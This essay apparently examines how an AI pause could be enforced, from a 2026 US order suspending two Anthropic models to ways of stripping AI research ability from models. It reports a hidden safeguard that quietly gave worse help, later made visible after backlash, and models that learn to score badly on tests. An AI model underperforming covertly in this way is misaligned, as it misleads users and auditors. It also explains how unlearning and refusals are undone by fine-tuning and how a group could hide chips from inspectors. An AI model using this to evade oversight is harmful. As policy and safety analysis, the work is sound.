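A US government order has already led one frontier developer to switch off its best models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Anthropic believed the order was issued because the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities could be bypassed. The company disagreed that this justified recalling the model, but complied.

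The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly tell which of them were foreign nationals, and Amazon's cloud service cut off access in every region at Anthropic's request. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that access was gone by the next day.

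The suspension lasted less than three weeks. The government lifted the controls and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had meanwhile added software to block attempts to get around the safeguard (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

This is a good precedent for cutting off customers, because one government did it in about a day using export controls, which had previously focused on chips and chipmaking tools. It is a much weaker precedent for a ban on AI R&D, because Anthropic kept the weights and its other models stayed online. The company declined to tell Reuters whether its foreign-born staff would lose access, so it is unclear how much the order affected its internal work. An order to stop using the models for research would have needed auditors to check that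 Anthropic obeyed.

### Models that anyone can download

An order like this can't recall an open-weight model, so the obvious objection to all five rules is that a group planning a secret restart would use one and leave no records for an auditor.

Supporters of a pause can reply that running models on a large scale takes many chips, which inspectors can look for. Under the MIRI draft, anyone with more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) or the equivalent would have to keep them at a declared site. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

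These limits would not stop a small group from consulting a strong model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2.5, with 1.04 trillion weights, takes up 1,040 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so a slightly compressed copy would fit on a cluster that nobody has to declare. By the draft's figures, the same 16 chips could also train the model further, reaching the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days.

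A full engineering team would need more chips. By the earlier estimate, 50 people using agents heavily would keep 400 to 500 chips busy, which is well over the limit but still few enough that inspectors might miss them. The team could also spread the chips over 30 sites. Training needs fast connections between chips, but agents can work separately and exchange text over an ordinary internet connection. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables as one way to prevent secret training, but agents running on those chips could still write training code.

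Inspectors are therefore more likely to catch the training run than the preparations for it. With an open-weight model, a team could write and test most of its pipeline on a few hundred hidden chips. If it then started the 10,000-chip run in the earlier example, inspectors would probably notice, and other governments would have up to five months to respond before it finished. If it instead extended an existing checkpoint on 1,000 chips, inspectors might not notice, and even if they did, other governments would have only about ten weeks to respond. Governments might do better to look for groups collecting chips, since that happens before the run begins.

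Rules on custody and use would still limit how good a model such a group could obtain. In Singularity-Bench, agents with proprietary models did about twice as well as agents with open-weight ones, so keeping the strongest weights away from a secret project would slow it down, as long as nobody had already stolen a copy. Altering a model before its release can also limit what it can do.

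## Removing AI research ability from a model

Legal limits on use require somebody to watch what people do with a model. If a developer could remove AI R&D ability and leave everything else, people could use the model freely during a pause, and even a stolen copy would be little help with a restart. No published study seems to have tried this. The nearest experiments remove knowledge of biology, medicine or cybersecurity, and a developer would have to adapt one of their methods:

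| Method | What changes | Works on a finished model? | If someone else holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | How the model responds | Yes | A little further training undoes it |
| Classifiers | Nothing in the model; a separate program blocks requests | Yes | They can run the model without the classifier |
| Unlearning | The weights the skill uses | Yes | The skill usually comes back after a little further training |
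| Data filtering | What the model learns in the first place | No | The skill takes much longer to restore |
| Confining a skill to removable parts | Where the model stores what it learns | Usually no | In small models, about as durable as data filtering |

### Refusals and classifiers

Refusal training fine-tunes a model on forbidden requests paired with refusals. This teaches the model to refuse but leaves the knowledge in its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, have consistently undone existing protections against tampering.

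A classifier checks requests and answers and blocks those that match a forbidden topic. Anthropic recently added a check that uses less compute, in which the model assesses each conversation right after answering. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5 this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 1% of the others. At those rates, the company in the earlier example, whose agents do a million tasks a day, would get 7,800 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones a day. The real results would probably be worse, because AI R&D looks more like ordinary work than most misuse does.

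Anthropic has already tried to limit AI R&D this way. The system card for Fable 5, published on June 9, 2026, described safeguards against requests for help with "frontier LLM development". Willison (2026) quotes its examples: pre-training pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's worry that Claude might speed up other developers without comparable safeguards.

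The model would give worse help with such requests, without refusing them or telling the user. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* lists the methods as prompt changes, light fine-tuning, and steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its behavior. Forethought argued that hiding the reduced help conflicted with Anthropic's published promise that Claude would be open about any way it was holding back.

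AI researchers were furious. Fortune (2026) reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that AI labs use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard responded to the policy by suggesting that the leading lab should be the one to give up using its best model for frontier research. Anthropic apologized the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible, sending flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and letting the user know.

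Anthropic had chosen hidden safeguards partly because users can probe visible ones to find out what gets through. In a statement reposted by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company said it could aim hidden safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives. Someone planning a secret restart of training would certainly probe the visible ones. The fallback also leaves users with a capable model, since Opus 4.8 was good enough to write the code for every experiment in the *TasteVal* study.

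### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it loses its knowledge of a subject. In a widely used method called RMU, the developer supplies text on that subject and ordinary text. Training pushes the model's internal activity on the subject text toward a fixed random pattern, while keeping its activity on the ordinary text close to what it was. This takes little compute compared with pre-training, and a company could apply it to a retained model during a pause.

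Unlearning mostly hides a model's knowledge rather than removing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods and found that none prevented relearning once the experimenters tried enough learning rates.

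Several newer methods last longer. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applied its method to a model with seven billion weights, then retrained the model on 60 examples of the forbidden biology, a very mild attempt to restore the knowledge. The model scored 36% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, compared with 63% for a model treated with a standard method. Guessing gives 25%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also found that less of the removed knowledge came back with its method. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) first locates the parts of the network that a skill depends on and then alters them. This slowed recovery in every test, but strong retraining still brought part of the skill back.

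*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most durable result for finished models. Its method, which is for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts whose use rises most on text about the forbidden subject. During training, forbidden text changes only the new experts, and the old ones learn to handle ordinary text without them. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

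Jin and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion weights. They trained each version on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out the life sciences, and measured how much biology came back. The scores are percentages on WMDP-Bio:

| Version of the model | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| RMU | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| New experts deleted after the further training | 32.4 | 42.8 |
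| New experts deleted before the further training | 32.4 | 63.0 |

Only the developer can get the 42.8%, because it requires putting the experts back for the further training and deleting them again before release. The last row represents someone who downloads the released model and trains it further. The score there doubled even though the training text contained no biology, and a person trying to restore the skill would presumably use text that did. Putting the deleted experts back raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so a company that kept them for authorized users would also have to guard them.

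Unlearning is more useful when the developer keeps control of the weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested survived fine-tuning, but that the developer could then repeat the removal with little compute. A company that let customers fine-tune a model on its own servers could do this after every fine-tuning run.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

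A model that was never trained on a subject has no hidden knowledge of it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dangerous biology. They had a language model list telltale terms from about 24,000 biology papers. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

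O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the text the filter had removed, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which cost roughly $100 to rent. They acknowledge that this isn't much, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more. They think the bigger obstacle is getting good text to train on, since the WMDP texts and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

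That obstacle would hardly exist for AI R&D, because papers and code about training models are free on the web. Computing would not be a serious obstacle either. Training a model with 200 billion active weights on a hundred times as many tokens would take

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹⁰) = 3.6 × 10²² FLOP

At the chip speed and rental prices used earlier, that would cost about $70,000 and fall within the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of old models.

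Training data can be filtered by token instead of by whole document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens from the training data, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, had picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to using a thirtieth of the computing. The token-filtered model did about as badly as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology. The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model.

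Filtering works only during pre-training, and a pause would forbid pre-training a new frontier model. A company would therefore have to train the filtered model before the pause began, while it was still competing with companies whose models could help with research.

### Confining a skill to removable parts

Some training methods let a model learn everything but keep one subject in a part of the network that the developer can delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the idea. For each example, the training program computes a gradient, a number for every weight that shows how changing it would affect the error. In the simplest case, the program then makes this update:

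change in weight = −learning rate × *m* × gradient

In ordinary training, *m* is always 1. In gradient routing, the developer reserves some weights for the forbidden subject. When an example is about that subject, *m* is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for the rest.

Working with Anthropic, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a version called selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including 64 of the layer's 4,096 neurons. For some of the non-biology articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

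The researchers then retrained the model until it was as good at biology as a model that still had its biology knowledge. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model that had never seen biology or related subjects, while a model treated with RMU took only 50. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds as many as the original training data contained, so the model had to learn most of the subject again. Removing biology this way made the original training about 5% less efficient.

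Gradient masking also works despite some labeling mistakes, which would be common in any attempt to label every web page that teaches something about AI training. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. The part of the model they kept learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens. Once the reserved part has specialized, unlabeled text on the same subject mostly changes that part.

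In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code because it was rare compared with the other languages in the training data. In models with up to five billion weights, removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. When only half of the data was labeled, removal worked much better than filtering. It left the model as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering.

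Of these experiments, removing Lisp comes closest to removing a skill that AI engineers use. But a model without Lisp can still program in Python, so this is a better precedent for removing one company's code than for removing the ability to train models. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate a forbidden skill from a wanted one if the two overlap heavily. They also don't know whether the separation lasts through post-training.

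### How much AI research shares with other work

The main reason to doubt that AI research ability can be removed from a model is that it overlaps with ordinary programming. Training code is ordinary programming with some linear algebra and statistics, and most users who want to keep a retained model want it for programming. A keyword filter would have to include "checkpoint" and "optimizer", which also appear in writing about databases. A capable model could also work out much of the removed skill from textbooks that nobody would think to filter.

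Even removing biology damaged knowledge of related subjects. When Jin and colleagues removed it, subjects such as medicine and genetics made up 15% of the questions on a general-knowledge test but accounted for more than half of the drop in the score. Removing cybersecurity did less harm to general knowledge, but in some cases it badly damaged mathematical ability. With their method, Gemma 4's score on school mathematics fell from 71% to 54%, though later training recovered almost all of the loss. An older unlearning method cut Qwen3.5's score on the same test from 86% to zero, while its general-knowledge score fell by only four points. The mathematics test requires the model to write out its answer and the general-knowledge test does not, so the older method may have damaged the model's writing more than its arithmetic. Either kind of damage would make the model unsuitable for programming.

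Documents can also supply facts that a model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave their filtered models each question with the summary of a paper containing the answer. The models did well because they could still read and reason. A further treatment that scrambles a model's internal activity on the forbidden subject prevented this, but no model withstood both further training and supplied documents. In AI engineering, the documents can be very short, like the page of notes that enabled a model to write kernels for an unfamiliar chip, and a group with a dispersed company's archive would have far more material than that.

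There is still a reasonable case for removing less. Most programmers never need to know why a run on 10,000 chips stalls, or which small experiments predict the result of a large one. Little public text covers these subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Rathi and Radford also managed to remove medicine while keeping biology, which is encouraging. A developer could therefore remove the details of large-scale training with little effect on ordinary users. Beginners using such a model might not know which documents to give it to fill the gaps. If the removal reduced the model's engineering speedup from four times to two, the 13.5-month restart in the earlier example would take 17 months.

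Internal models trained on a company's own code are probably the best candidates for this kind of removal. The company could keep what a model learns from that code in a removable module, and delete the module if a pause began or before it handed the weights to anyone else. It would also have to restrict access to the code files, since an agent could otherwise read them. None of these methods can change the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

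### Checking that the ability is gone

A low score on a test of AI research does not prove that a model lacks the ability. The model may have learned to do badly on such tests, and its developer may welcome this, because some of the proposed rules would allow wider use of a model with a low score. The first version of Fable 5's safeguards showed how easily a test could produce a misleading score without anyone intending to cheat. Critics cited in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* feared that academics would not be able to benchmark the model. Someone testing it through the ordinary service might have measured the weakened version without knowing. Auditors would need to test the weights directly, with no classifier in between.

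To check whether a skill has been removed or only hidden, researchers train the model briefly on the forbidden subject and test whether the skill returns. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens for each subject and recorded the best result at any point during training. If a skill returns after much less training than it would take to learn from scratch, it was probably hidden rather than removed. Shilov and colleagues could make this comparison because they had also trained models that had never seen biology. Auditors of a frontier model would have no such model for comparison, since nobody would train a second one just for the test.

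The result also depends on how hard the auditors try. The studies that searched most carefully for good training settings were often the ones that found unlearning weakest, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attack gives only a lower bound on what a determined person could recover. The test questions matter too. On the original WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could guess from the choices alone. For AI R&D, a better test would be to give the model real training jobs, once with manuals and once without.

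If a model quickly regained AI research ability after its removal, auditors could not easily tell whether the skill had been hidden or newly learned. A model that is excellent at programming might learn to write training code from a few examples, even if it had never known how. This makes little difference for a pause, because a team restarting AI development could give the model the same examples.
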